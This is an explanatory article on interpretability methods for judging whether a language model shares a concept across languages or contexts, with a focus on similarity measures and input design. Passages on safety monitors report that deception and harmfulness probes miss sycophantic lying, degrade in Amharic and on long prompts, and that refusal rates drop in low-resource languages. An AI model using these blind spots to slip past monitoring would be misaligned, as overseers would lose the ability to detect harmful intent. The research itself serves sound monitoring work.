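# How Much Overlap Shows That a Model Shares a Concept Across Contexts? Measures, Baselines and Thresholds

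## What it means to say that a model shares a concept

Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside AI models, say that a language model *shares* a concept across contexts when it represents the concept in the same way in each of them. A context is any setting in which researchers can test the concept, such as a language, a subject domain, a prompt format or a kind of situation. They might claim that a model has a single representation of smallness for English, French and Chinese, or a single representation of dishonesty that covers both false statements and flattery. The evidence is nearly always a partial score. For example, two languages might have a third of their features in common, two sets of internal states might have a similarity of 0.7, or a lie detector built on one kind of lie might catch most lies of another kind. "Shares a concept" can mean at least four things,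 and whether a score supports the claim depends on which meaning is intended.

### What there is to compare

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector for each token, typically a list of thousands of numbers, called the token's *activation* at that layer. If the prompt *The opposite of "small" is* is translated into French and Chinese, then "small", "petit" and "小" each have their own activation at the tenth layer, and the question is what these activations have in common. A *representation* is the set of activations that the model produces at one layer for a chosen set of inputs. For example, a thousand French sentences yield a French representation at layer ten, and their English translations yield an English one.

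One activation mixes many things. The vector for "petit" reflects size, but also that the word is an adjective, that the text is French and that a quotation mark has just opened. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to separate the mixture, by rewriting each activation as a sum of a few parts from a large dictionary. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) gives the usual form:

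$$\hat{\mathbf{h}} = \sum_f a_f(\mathbf{h})\,\mathbf{d}_f + \mathbf{b}$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the activation, $\hat{\mathbf{h}}$ is its reconstruction, each $\mathbf{d}_f$ is a fixed direction, $a_f(\mathbf{h})$ is the strength of that direction in this activation, and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant. A *feature* is one of these directions together with its strength. The dictionary may hold a hundred thousand directions, but at most a few hundred have nonzero strength on any given token. If one feature is active on "small", "petit" and "小" and inactive on "hot" and "chaud", a researcher would probably label it "smallness".

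A *transcoder* uses the same kind of sparse features as an SAE, but it predicts a layer's output instead of reproducing the input activation. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built a cross-layer version in *Circuit Tracing*, in which each feature reads from one layer and contributes to the predicted outputs of that layer and the later ones. These features replace part of the model's computation, so a researcher can trace how one feature affects another and, eventually, the next word.

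The last tool, a *probe*, needs labels. A researcher collects activations, labels each by whether the word means "small", and fits weights $\mathbf{w}$ and an offset $b$ so that $\sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}+b)$, a number between 0 and 1, is high for words that mean "small" and low for the rest. The weights are also a direction in activation space. A probe finds the best direction for a concept the researcher chose, whereas an SAE finds its directions without anyone naming a concept beforehand.

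### Four claims under one word

Suppose the model completes all three prompts correctly, with "large", "grand" and "大".

The weakest claim one could then make about the model's internals is that smallness is *readable* in each language. A separate probe for each language is enough to show this, provided that each one beats chance on examples outside its training set. Such probes do not show sharing in any stronger sense, since the English probe may rely on one direction and the French probe on a completely different one. They also do not show that the model uses the information. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as an example. If a probe predicts from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse a request, we can conclude that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the model represents refusal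 there, because an earlier layer may encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal.

A probe can also detect something that only correlates with the concept. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe how they retested some probes for truth. The original training statements included "Paris is the capital of France" but no negated sentences. When they added negations, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had picked up something that correlated with truth only in sentences of the original form.

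A different claim is that the two languages are *similarly arranged*, meaning that words close together in the English representation have translations close together in the French one. The standard score for this is centered kernel alignment (CKA). *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) describes CKA as running from 0, for no shared structure, to 1, for structures that are identical up to rotation, reflection and overall scaling. Because CKA ignores rotation, two languages can score 1 and still have no direction for smallness in common. Suppose every French activation were the English one turned by the same rotation $R$. Since $(R\mathbf{x})\cdot(R\mathbf{y}) = \mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{y}$, all the distances and angles within French would match those within English, and CKA would be exactly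 1. But the English probe, which computes $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}$ on English text, would compute $\mathbf{w}\cdot R\mathbf{x}$ on French text, and that value may be unrelated to $\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}$.

A score for arrangement also covers all the inputs together, so the concept of smallness may contribute almost nothing to a high score. A perfect score would guarantee that a concept readable in English is also readable in French with a newly fitted probe, but a score of 0.7 doesn't guarantee even that.

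People who speak of a "language-independent concept" usually mean that the contexts have the *same carrier*, meaning one direction or feature that stands for smallness in all three languages. Herrmann and Levinstein call this requirement "uniformity" in the case of truth, and they ask for the same decoding scheme in every domain. They would count truth stored along one line, but with the sign flipped for some subjects, as two schemes. The evidence for a common carrier is a probe that works unchanged in a new context, or a feature that is active on translations of a text and inactive on unrelated texts. A common carrier implies that the concept is readable in each context, but not that the arrangement is similar, because one direction among thousands can match while the rest differ.

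Negative results need as much care, because a probe can fail to transfer even when the model has a common direction for truth. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports on truth probes in the model Llama-3.3-70B. Probes trained on any one of five domains, each a different type of truth, worked well on the other four. A probe trained on another domain, a kind of lying called expectation-inverted, scored an AUROC of about 0.28 on those five. (AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.) A score that low means the probe tended to rank true and false the wrong way round. But a probe trained on all the domains at once did well on all of them, so directions that work for every domain exist, and training on a single domain had missed them.

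The strongest claim is that the concept of smallness has the *same causal role* in each language, meaning that one component contributes to the answer in the same way. Only an intervention can support this claim, with the researcher changing the component in each language and checking whether the effects on the output match. Even then, according to Joshi and colleagues, the result shows only that intervening on the component changes behaviour under the tested conditions, not that the component is *the* mechanism.

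Finding the same direction in two contexts is not enough to show that a model shares a concept between them, because a direction can be present without having its usual effect. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz et al., 2026) tests presence and effect separately, using a single direction for harmfulness. It scores prompts along the direction to measure whether harmfulness is decodable, and adds or removes the direction to test whether doing so changes refusal. On prompts in 23 languages, the direction separated harmful from harmless requests almost as well in languages with little training data as in English, but the refusal rate fell from 87.9% to 43.9%.

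Rahbar (2026), in *The Score Is Not the Structure*, also found a mismatch between probe transfer and intervention effects, using probes for grammatical agreement in seventeen languages. Probes transferred less well to more distant languages (a correlation of −0.66), though part of that trend may come from probes that did not work even in their own language. Adding one language's direction while the model processed another strengthened its preference for grammatical sentences more than adding a random direction of the same size did, but this effect did not reliably decline with distance. Probe transfer between languages would therefore have been a poor guide to where the intervention works best.

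Three of the four claims thus run roughly from weakest to strongest: the concept is readable across contexts, it has the same carrier, and that carrier plays the same causal role. Similarity of arrangement falls outside this order. The causal claim is less secure than it looks, because a strong enough push along a direction can change the output even if the model makes little use of that direction on its own.

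### One antonym task, two percentages

The running example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in October 2024. They gave the model the "opposite of small" prompt in English, French and Chinese. For each prompt they drew an attribution graph, whose nodes are the active features and whose edges are the effects of one feature on another, and then pruned it to the nodes and edges that contributed most to the answer. They grouped features with related meanings, and several of the groups (antonym, small, large) looked the same in all three languages.

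These multilingual groups contained 27 features. Of these, 20 (74%) were active on all three prompts, but only 10 (37%) appeared in the pruned graphs of all three. The proportion of features the model shares therefore depends on which of these two criteria counts as sharing.

The 74% figure bears on whether the languages have the same carrier, because these features are active whichever language the prompt is in. The 37% figure comes closer to measuring causal role, since a feature stays in a pruned graph only if it has enough influence on the answer. The other ten features active in all three languages may still affect the answer in each of them. Pruning in the manner of Ameisen and colleagues typically removes about nine in ten nodes and loses a fifth of the explained behaviour, so some of the removed nodes do matter. A feature just above the cut in English and just below it in Chinese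 counts as unshared. The graphs also leave out any influence that works by changing which earlier tokens the model attends to, and Lindsey and colleagues believe that the antonym features act on "large" in this way. Finally, the dictionary sometimes splits one concept into several near-duplicate features. If one duplicate is active in French and another in English, the count misses a real overlap, which is why Lindsey and colleagues call the generalisation they can detect a lower bound.

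Both figures may also overstate the overlap, because the 27 features are not a random sample. They come from groups the researchers had already judged to be multilingual, so neither percentage estimates how much of the whole model is common to the three languages.

Interventions in the same study lead to yet another answer. The researchers suppressed the antonym group in each language and replaced it with a group of synonym features taken from an English prompt. The model then produced a synonym of "small" in the right language every time. This took six times the features' normal activation, which is unnaturally strong, but the swap began to work at roughly four times normal in all three languages. Judged by groups of features, the causal role carried over in all three. That is compatible with 37%, because a group can have the same effect in each language even if some of its features differ.

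Anthropic's public summary, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), also reports that Haiku shares "more than twice the proportion" of its features between languages that a smaller model does. This proportion comes from a separate experiment on whole paragraphs and their translations. It is the number of features active in both versions divided by the number active in either. In preliminary work, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) found that this proportion rises with the length of the text.

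None of this makes the finding doubtful. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained small models on five languages and found the same broad pattern, with features shared by several languages in the middle layers and language-specific features nearer the first and last layers. They measured how evenly each feature's activity spreads across the languages, and this score can't be converted into a figure comparable to 74% or 37%.

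### No agreed cut-off

The field has no agreed threshold, for any of these measures, above which a concept counts as shared, and a single threshold could hardly suit all of them. Holmström and colleagues computed four sharing scores, each running from 0 to 1, for the same 21 models. If the threshold were 0.5, all six of the models they present as representative would pass on CKA, including OPT-6.7B, which scores 0.58 even though its training text was overwhelmingly English. Only two would pass on a score based on which languages appear among each token's nearest neighbours, where OPT-6.7B scores 0.15. Herrmann and Levinstein, who come from philosophy, set no number for uniformity either. They treat it as a matter of degree and a pragmatic requirement that the representation be consistent enough to be useful to the people measuring it.

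Safety work often relies on shared concepts for monitoring. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that look for cyberattack requests in the activations of Google's model. The probes add very little computation, because the model computes the activations anyway, and the paper's findings informed the probes that Google has deployed in public versions of Gemini. However, the paper reports that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. Anyone who relies on such a monitor assumes that the model represents harmful intent the same way in contexts where nobody trained the probe. Whether that representation causes the model's behavior matters less for monitoring, since a probe can detect intent from a direction that has no causal role, but it matters a great deal to a developer who wants to make a model safer by intervening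 on the direction itself.

Some of these assumptions are known to fail. The probes in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* scored above 0.95 in the domains they were trained on, but those trained on other kinds of dishonesty did not detect sycophantic lying, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Other assumptions are untested. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), a study of deception probes, used only English and leaves other languages as an open question.

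An easy test can also make a bet look safe. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) trained a harmfulness probe on English and applied it unchanged to nine other languages. When the harmless prompts came from an unrelated source, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.977 in Amharic, which fits the result of Aziz and colleagues. When the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones in wording, the Amharic score dropped to 0.561, little better than guessing, while French stayed at 0.993. The paper is inconsistent about which test prompts counted as harmful, so the direction of the drop is more reliable than its size. Even so, someone who had seen only the easy test would have deployed the probe as a monitor in Amharic.

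## Choosing which inputs to compare

Balani and Panda's harmfulness probe went from excellent to nearly useless in Amharic when only the test prompts changed. Every measure of sharing can vary like this, because it depends on which inputs researchers choose.

To test whether a model shares the concept of smallness between English and French, researchers must choose which sentences to include and how to pair them. They usually pair translations, though a study of truthfulness would also pair each true statement with a false one. They may group the sentences into categories, such as rooms, animals and sums of money, and compare category averages instead of single sentences. Then they choose the tokens at which to read activations and, if they choose several, how to pool the activations into one vector. This produces a table of vectors for each language, with one row per sentence or category,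 and similarity measures are computed from these two tables.

### Which vowels, and how many

The clearest measurement of how much these decisions matter comes from speech. In most domains nobody knows the right answer, so a researcher can show that a choice changes a score but not that it makes the score wrong. *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (Khaous and Wisniewski, 2026) uses vowels because phoneticians can place each one on a two-dimensional map using the two lowest resonances of the vocal tract, which standard signal processing recovers from a recording. The distances between vowels on this map give a reference that doesn't depend on any of the models.

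They took recordings in fifteen languages, which have between five (Spanish) and 28 (English) vowel categories, and scored 27 representations against the reference. For each representation, they averaged the vectors of each vowel's instances, computed the distance between every pair of vowels, and correlated the ranking of those distances with the ranking on the acoustic map. This procedure is called representational similarity analysis (RSA). The median score was 0.90 for pre-trained speech and audio models, 0.85 for simple, unlearned spectral features, and 0.50 for networks with random weights. The advantage of pre-training over simple features, the kind of result a paper would report, is therefore only about 0.05.

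To see how far this advantage depends on the categories, they compared one speech model with one set of spectral features on English. They drew 500 random sets of five vowels, 500 of seven, and so on up to twenty, and also used all 28. The average gap changed by only about 0.005 between five vowels and 28, but the gap for any one set depended heavily on which vowels were in it. Two analysts who each picked five vowels at random would report gaps that differ by 0.146 on average, when the gap they are both trying to measure is 0.0545, so one could easily conclude that pre-training helps a lot and the other that it hurts.

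The spread shrinks as the sets get larger. The standard deviation of the gap was 0.144 for sets of five vowels, 0.047 for twelve and 0.023 for twenty, although larger sets drawn from the same 28 vowels also agree more because they share more vowels. A phonetician would not pick vowels at random, but the spread at five vowels fell by only a fifth when Khaous and Wisniewski kept just the sets that covered the map about as well as real languages do.

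Merging categories also changes the result. When Khaous and Wisniewski merged the 28 English vowels into twelve, scores rose by an average of 0.12 for the six weakest representations and 0.03 for the six strongest, so coarse categories make weak models look closer to strong ones. Setting a minimum vowel duration can change the result too. Researchers often discard very short vowels because their resonances are hard to estimate. In Polish, the only language where the spectral features were ahead, raising the minimum from 0 to 100 milliseconds shrank their lead from 0.047 to 0.002. Khaous and Wisniewski had predicted that the cut-off would harm results most in languages where it most distorted the mix of vowels, but the correlation was 0.118, indistinguishable from zero. The only way to learn what a cut-off does is therefore to rerun the analysis with several.

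A better similarity measure can't fix a poor choice of inputs. Measures differ mainly in which transformations of the vectors they ignore, such as rotation, and none of them can restore a row that the analyst left out or split a row that the analyst merged. When Khaous and Wisniewski replaced RSA with CKA, and then with a measure that rotates one set of vectors to fit the other, pre-training still had an advantage of about the same size. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) proves that loose and strict measures agree for minimal networks that solve a hard enough task. But the theorem defines agreement over a fixed set of inputs, so it doesn't help an analyst choose that set.

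The ranking of models was mostly stable. It correlated at 0.92 or more between the shortest and longest cut-offs, between two ways of computing distance, and between random draws of fourteen English vowels. With draws of five vowels, the correlation fell to 0.54, and to 0.31 without the untrained networks and the image model that served as controls. Rankings of the languages were much less stable, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.79 and wide uncertainty. It was therefore usually safe to conclude that one model recovers vowels better than another, but not that the models recover French vowels better than Polish ones. Multilingual research should be cautious about this, because many of its claims compare languages in this way.

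It is unknown how well the numbers apply to text. The results on which vowels to compare come only from English, and grouping matters only when a row averages several inputs. If each row is a single sentence, the analyst still has to decide which sentences to include.

### Which tokens to read

With text, the choice of tokens can halve a score. In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) used translated sentences to compute CKA between separate models, each trained on a single language, for 36 language pairs. Averaging over all the tokens in a sentence gave 0.72. Giving more weight to later tokens, which in a left-to-right model carry information about more of the sentence, gave 0.78. Comparing each word with its translation gave 0.38. All three scores were far above those for shuffled translations (0.15, 0.17 and 0.03 respectively), but only the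 first two would pass a threshold of 0.5. For a question about a single concept such as smallness, the word-level score is more relevant.

Pooling can reduce a score to zero. One measure that Holmström and colleagues tested is the fraction of tokens whose activations fit another language's cluster better than their own. For the largest BLOOM model, it peaked at 0.79 on single tokens but was zero at every layer on sentence averages. They also drew 10,000 tokens from each language, because tokenizers split some languages into more pieces than others, which would otherwise give those languages more weight. Measures can also disagree when they use the same pooled inputs. CKA and a neuron-by-neuron correlation used identical sentence averages, but the rank correlation with performance on tasks in other languages was 0.14 for CKA and 0.84 for the neuron-by-neuron measure.

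Reading only the last token avoids averaging but makes the comparison depend on how each input ends. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that vectors for steering a model's language worked better when built from averages than from last tokens, and attributes this to the last token's sensitivity to position and closing punctuation.

A prompt template can create similarity by itself. Al Ali, Hämmerl and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment*, compared five ways of turning a sentence into one vector. One wraps the sentence in an English prompt that asks for its meaning in one word, and they warn that the resulting vectors partly reflect how well the language is aligned with English. Their alternative gives the model five descriptions in the sentence's own language, each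 followed by the thing described, then adds the sentence as a sixth description and takes the vector at the token just before the answer.

### What translations share besides meaning

One English sentence in FLORES, the collection of translations that many of these studies use, includes the words "Nadal bagged 88% net points in the match". A French translation will also contain "Nadal" and "88", and will probably be about as long. A measure could therefore match the two sentences even if the model represented nothing about winning or tennis. Comparing translations with shuffled pairs, as Zhou and colleagues did, doesn't rule this out, because shuffling separates the names and numbers along with the meanings. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) has the same problem, because it compares 2,000 translation pairs with a baseline of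 each Finnish sentence's average similarity to 50 random English ones.

Tokens shared by two languages are a problem even when they mean different things in each. In *False Friends Are Not Foes* (2025), the two languages in some bilingual models shared only the 500 tokens least similar in meaning. For some language families, the models gave these tokens similar embeddings simply because they were shared. Comparing close languages with distant ones won't separate the effects of vocabulary from those of grammar, because *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found that linguistic distance correlates strongly with how many tokens two languages share.

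The strictest test compares inputs that share no tokens. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) trained one model on arithmetic in two artificial languages with no tokens in common. The structures that produced the answers overlapped strongly between the languages and affected the output. Yet when the only operation was modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock), the model did not align each number with its counterpart in the other language. When the arithmetic also included an operation in which order matters, the model aligned most numbers. So a model can align concepts without shared tokens, but a large overlap in how it computes answers does not guarantee that individual concepts match.

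Shared topics are harder to remove from a comparison than shared names. A standard test asks whether a sentence's nearest neighbour in the other language is its translation, and on FLORES, good sentence encoders make no errors for many language pairs. Chen, Heffernan and colleagues (2023), in *xSIM++*, point out that the candidate sentences have little meaning in common. If only one sentence in a thousand is about tennis, an encoder can find its translation by topic alone. They added altered copies of the English sentences, swapping names, changing numbers, inserting negations or replacing adjectives with their opposites, so that "in good shape" became "in bad shape". The test was meant to predict which of two encoders would find translations in bulk text better. The original version predicted this correctly 35% of the time and the harder version 72%. But they altered only the English side,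 so the test can't show whether an encoder would confuse altered sentences in the other language.

Confounds can also hide a shared concept. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) shows that simple features dominate similarity scores. Two networks that compute the same complicated function from different input features can look less similar to each other than to a network that computes only simple functions.

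### Subtracting input similarity

An older remedy is to leave the inputs alone and correct the score. Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, start from the matrix $K$ of similarities between every pair of inputs, as the network represents them, and the matrix $K^0$ of similarities between the raw inputs. They then subtract as much of the second as a linear regression allows:

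$$dK = K - \hat{\alpha} K^0$$

The number $\hat{\alpha}$ makes the remainder as small as possible. The correction does this for both networks and computes CKA on the remainders, after a small adjustment that keeps CKA well defined. In the main example, two image classifiers whose weights had been scrambled with random noise scored 0.99 at the first layer, while a trained classifier and its fine-tuned version scored 0.95. After the correction, the scrambled pair scored 0.43 and the fine-tuned pair scored 0.72, which is the expected order.

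They also fine-tuned a multilingual model separately on English, Spanish, Polish and Russian, expecting it to change more for languages less like English. The rank correlation with language similarity was −0.36 for plain CKA and 0.92 for the corrected version, though four languages are very few for a correlation.

The correction assumes that input similarity simply adds to the similarity inside the network, and it helps mostly in early layers. Translations have different raw inputs, so someone also has to decide how to measure the similarity between them. If $K^0$ comes from word embeddings, the subtraction will remove part of the meaning along with the surface features. It is safer to build $K^0$ only from features that should not count as evidence of a shared concept, such as names, digits, length and topic.

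Later work has found problems that this subtraction doesn't fix. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) shows that when the inputs have symmetries, networks that do the same job equally well can arrange those inputs very differently, some keeping the underlying factors separate and others mixing them completely. Subtracting multiples of the same $K^0$ from two different matrices will generally leave them different. The correction, like the choice of measure, also can't change which inputs are in the table. It is better to choose inputs for which the confounds don't vary with the concept.

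### A design for one concept in two languages

For smallness in English and French, each item can consist of four sentences. "The kitchen was small" and "La cuisine était petite" are the matched pair. "The kitchen was large" and "La cuisine était grande" are distractors, which keep the topic, template and length and change only the concept. Write $e_+$ and $f_+$ for the activations on the "small" sentences, $e_-$ and $f_-$ for those on the "large" ones, and $s$ for any similarity between two vectors. The item's score is then

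$$D = s(e_+, f_+) + s(e_-, f_-) - s(e_+, f_-) - s(e_-, f_+)$$

If $s$ is the dot product, $D$ equals $(e_+ - e_-)\cdot(f_+ - f_-)$. Anything that adds the same vector to the activations for both English sentences, such as the kitchen or the past tense, cancels out, and the same is true for the French sentences. A positive $D$ means the change from large to small moves the activations in a similar direction in both languages.

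The comparison should use activations from the last token of the adjective or from a fixed position after it. In a left-to-right model, the activations before the adjective are identical in the "small" and "large" versions of a sentence, so averaging over the whole sentence would dilute the difference.

Some confounds remain. A small kitchen is usually worse than a large one, so $D$ might reflect good and bad instead of size. To separate the two, the set needs items where small is better, such as risks. The French words "petite" and "grande" also resemble the English words "petite" and "grand", which is a reason to repeat the test in Chinese.

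Comparing true and false statements requires a similar precaution. "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is the capital of Spain" differ in truth, but also in how often the two names occur together in ordinary text. Adding negated versions, as Herrmann and Levinstein did when they retested truth probes, helps separate these differences, because "Paris is not the capital of France" is false but still contains the familiar pair.

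Finally, the researcher should hold out some categories for the final test, for example by choosing the layer and token position on rooms and animals, then computing the reported score on risks, sums of money and periods of time. Choosing and testing on the same data inflates results. Khaous and Wisniewski estimate that picking each model's best layer accounted for 46% of the margin they measured for pre-training. The data should be split by category, because a random split of sentences would put kitchens in both sets. Rotating the held-out categories and reporting $D$ for each one shows how far the concept extends. If $D$ is clearly positive for rooms and animals but near zero for risks and money, the evidence supports a shared concept of physical size, not of smallness in general.

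## Choosing a measure of similarity between representations

Let $X$ be the table of English activations and $Y$ the table of French ones. Row $i$ of $X$, $\mathbf{x}_i$, is the activation on the $i$th English sentence, and row $i$ of $Y$, $\mathbf{y}_i$, is the activation on its translation. Both tables have $n$ rows and $p$ columns, one column for each *neuron* (a coordinate of the activation). A similarity measure reduces the two tables to one number. What we can conclude from a high score depends mostly on which differences between the tables the measure ignores.

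Most popular similarity measures come from research that compares different networks. Two networks trained from different random starting points need not store the same thing in the same neuron, so a useful measure has to ignore at least the order of the neurons, and usually any rotation. But English and French representations at one layer of one model use the same neurons, and the next layer applies the same weights to both, so a rotation between them affects what the model computes afterwards. A measure that ignores rotation therefore cannot establish a common carrier.

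### Eight measures

*Mean cosine similarity* compares each activation with its partner:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\frac{\mathbf{x}_i\cdot\mathbf{y}_i}{\|\mathbf{x}_i\|\,\|\mathbf{y}_i\|}$$

Cosine similarity ignores the length of each vector. Rotating one table of activations or adding a constant vector to every row changes the score. Cosine similarity is therefore evidence about whether two contexts have the same carrier, but only weak evidence, because it compares whole activations and smallness may be a tiny part of them.

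*Average neuron-wise correlation* compares columns instead of rows:

$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{j}\mathrm{corr}(X_{\cdot j},\,Y_{\cdot j})$$

The score is high when a neuron that is unusually active on an English sentence is also unusually active on its translation. Shifting a neuron's activity or rescaling it by a positive factor doesn't change the score, so each neuron counts equally however much its activity varies. Rotating the representations does change the score, however. The score also provides evidence about the same-carrier claim, with single neurons as the candidate carriers. Most concepts probably correspond to directions that mix many neurons, so we can infer little about any one concept from a middling score.

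*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) looks for a direction in each table such that the projections onto the two directions correlate as strongly as possible. It then looks for a second pair, uncorrelated with the first, and so on:

$$\rho_i=\max_{\mathbf{u}_i,\mathbf{v}_i}\mathrm{corr}(X\mathbf{u}_i,\,Y\mathbf{v}_i),\qquad \mathrm{CCA}=\frac{1}{p}\sum_i\rho_i$$

CCA gives the same score after any invertible linear map of the activations, even one that stretches some directions a thousandfold. It helps show whether a concept is readable in each context, because a score of 1 means that whatever a linear probe can read in English, another linear probe can read in French. But Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) showed in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* that no measure with this invariance works when the activations have more dimensions than there are data points.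 With 1,000 sentence pairs and 4,096 neurons, a linear map can normally turn any table of activations into any other, so every correlation that CCA finds will be 1, even if the translations are shuffled.

*SVCCA* reduces this problem by first discarding the low-variance directions in each table, for example by keeping just enough to account for 99% of the variance, and then running CCA on the directions it kept. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) groups it with CCA as a comparison up to linear maps, but that holds only within the kept directions. A linear map of the full table can change which directions are kept, so only rotation and overall rescaling are sure to leave the SVCCA result unchanged.

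*Linear CKA* compares the sentences within each language first. After subtracting each column's mean, it forms the matrices $K=XX^\top$ and $L=YY^\top$, which hold the dot product of every sentence with every other. It then takes the cosine between these two matrices, treated as long lists of numbers:

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\langle K,L\rangle}{\|K\|_F\,\|L\|_F}=\frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

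Here $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. Rotation, reflection and overall rescaling don't change CKA, which helps assess whether the two contexts are similarly arranged. In *Constructing Representational Similarity Metrics*, Harvey (2025) derives both CKA and CCA by comparing what decoders can recover, so a high CKA is also some evidence about readability in general, though not about smallness in particular.

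*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA), the method that Khaous and Wisniewski used on vowels, correlates distances. *The Geometry of Updates* (2026) writes it as the Spearman correlation, which compares only rankings, between the two lists of pairwise distances:

$$\mathrm{RSA}=\mathrm{corr}_{\text{Spearman}}\big(\{\|\mathbf{x}_a-\mathbf{x}_b\|\}_{a<b},\ \{\|\mathbf{y}_a-\mathbf{y}_b\|\}_{a<b}\big)$$

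RSA uses the same dot products as CKA, since $\|\mathbf{x}_a-\mathbf{x}_b\|^2=\|\mathbf{x}_a\|^2+\|\mathbf{x}_b\|^2-2\,\mathbf{x}_a\cdot\mathbf{x}_b$, and it also measures how activations are arranged relative to one another. It is unaffected by rotation, shifts, overall rescaling and any distortion that preserves the order of the distances. Some researchers replace the distance with one minus the correlation between two activations. This version is sensitive to rotation, as Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) note in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*.

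*Procrustes distance* rotates one table to fit the other as closely as possible and measures what is left over:

$$\min_{R^\top R=I}\|Y-XR\|_F^2=\|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\|X^\top Y\|_*$$

The last term is the sum of the singular values of $X^\top Y$. Researchers usually centre both tables and scale them to unit norm first, so that the result runs from 0 (identical up to rotation) to 2. Like CKA, the measure then ignores shifts, rotation and overall scale, and measures arrangement. It also returns the best rotation $R$, which CKA does not.

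Finally, *mutual nearest-neighbour overlap* finds the $k$ nearest neighbours of each sentence within its own language, written $N_k$, and counts how many the two languages have in common:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i\frac{|N_k(\mathbf{x}_i)\cap N_k(\mathbf{y}_i)|}{k}$$

This measures local arrangement. With ordinary distances, it is unaffected by rotation, shifts, rescaling and any other change that keeps each point's nearest neighbours the same, such as moving two well-separated clusters further apart. Some papers divide by the size of the union of the two neighbour sets instead of by $k$, which gives a lower score. If five of ten neighbours match, dividing by $k$ gives 0.5 and dividing by the size of the union gives 0.33.

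None of the eight bears on causal role, because all of them take activations as given and never change anything in the model.

### A rotated square

A small example shows how much these scores can differ. Suppose activations have only two coordinates. In English, the first is 1 for "small" and −1 for "large", and the second is 1 for a kitchen and −1 for a garden, so the four sentences lie at the corners of a square. In French, the square is rotated by 90 degrees, so an English sentence at $(a,b)$ has its translation at $(-b,a)$.

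| Sentence | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| small kitchen | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| small garden | (1, −1) | (1, 1) |
| large kitchen | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) |
| large garden | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) |

Both $X^\top X$ and $Y^\top Y$ are four times the identity matrix, and $X^\top Y$ is four times a rotation matrix. Each has a squared norm of 32, so CKA is $32/(\sqrt{32}\sqrt{32})=1$. Adjacent corners are still adjacent, so every sentence also keeps its two nearest neighbours, and the languages are identical by these measures.

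Yet the cosine between each sentence and its translation is 0. For the small kitchen, the dot product is $1\times(-1)+1\times 1=0$. An English probe for size, which uses the first coordinate and predicts "small" when it is positive, classifies both French gardens as small and both French kitchens as large, so its accuracy is at chance. A probe newly trained on French could read size perfectly from the second coordinate. Size is therefore readable in both languages, and the sentences are arranged the same way relative to one another, but the two languages encode size along different directions.

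### Why unrelated activations can look alike

Adding $(10, 10)$ to all eight points moves the English points to (11, 11), (11, 9), (9, 11) and (9, 9), and the French points to the same four positions in a different order. Every vector now lies within six degrees of the diagonal. The lowest cosine between an English sentence and a French one is $198/202$, or 0.98, between (11, 9) and (9, 11). True translations have an average cosine of 0.995, but so do mismatched sentences. Reporting only the average for true translations would suggest near-perfect sharing, although the English size probe is as useless in French as before.

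Activations tend to cluster in a narrow cone or a few directions, which is called *anisotropy*. In its simplest form, all activations contain the same large component, so any two of them have a high cosine similarity, and the differences that carry meaning hardly affect it. A mean cosine of 0.9 therefore can't be interpreted without the cosine for unrelated pairs from the same layer.

Subtracting the mean removes the common component. In the example, it returns the cosines of true pairs to 0. With real data, the analyst must choose between one mean for both languages and a separate mean for each. Separate means also remove any constant vector that marks a text as French, which is usually right when studying smallness. CKA, CCA and neuron-wise correlation centre each table separately by definition, so the shift doesn't affect them. The design in the previous section, which compares the change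 from "large" to "small" in each language, also cancels a constant vector if it uses dot products.

Neighbour overlap and RSA are unaffected by shifts only when they use ordinary distances. Under cosine similarity, the small kitchen's nearest neighbour in shifted English is the large garden, because (11, 11) and (9, 9) point in the same direction. In shifted French, the small garden and the large kitchen lie on that diagonal instead, so they are each other's nearest neighbours. With $k=1$, the neighbour overlap falls from a possible 1 to 0, although only the arrangement's distance from the origin has changed.

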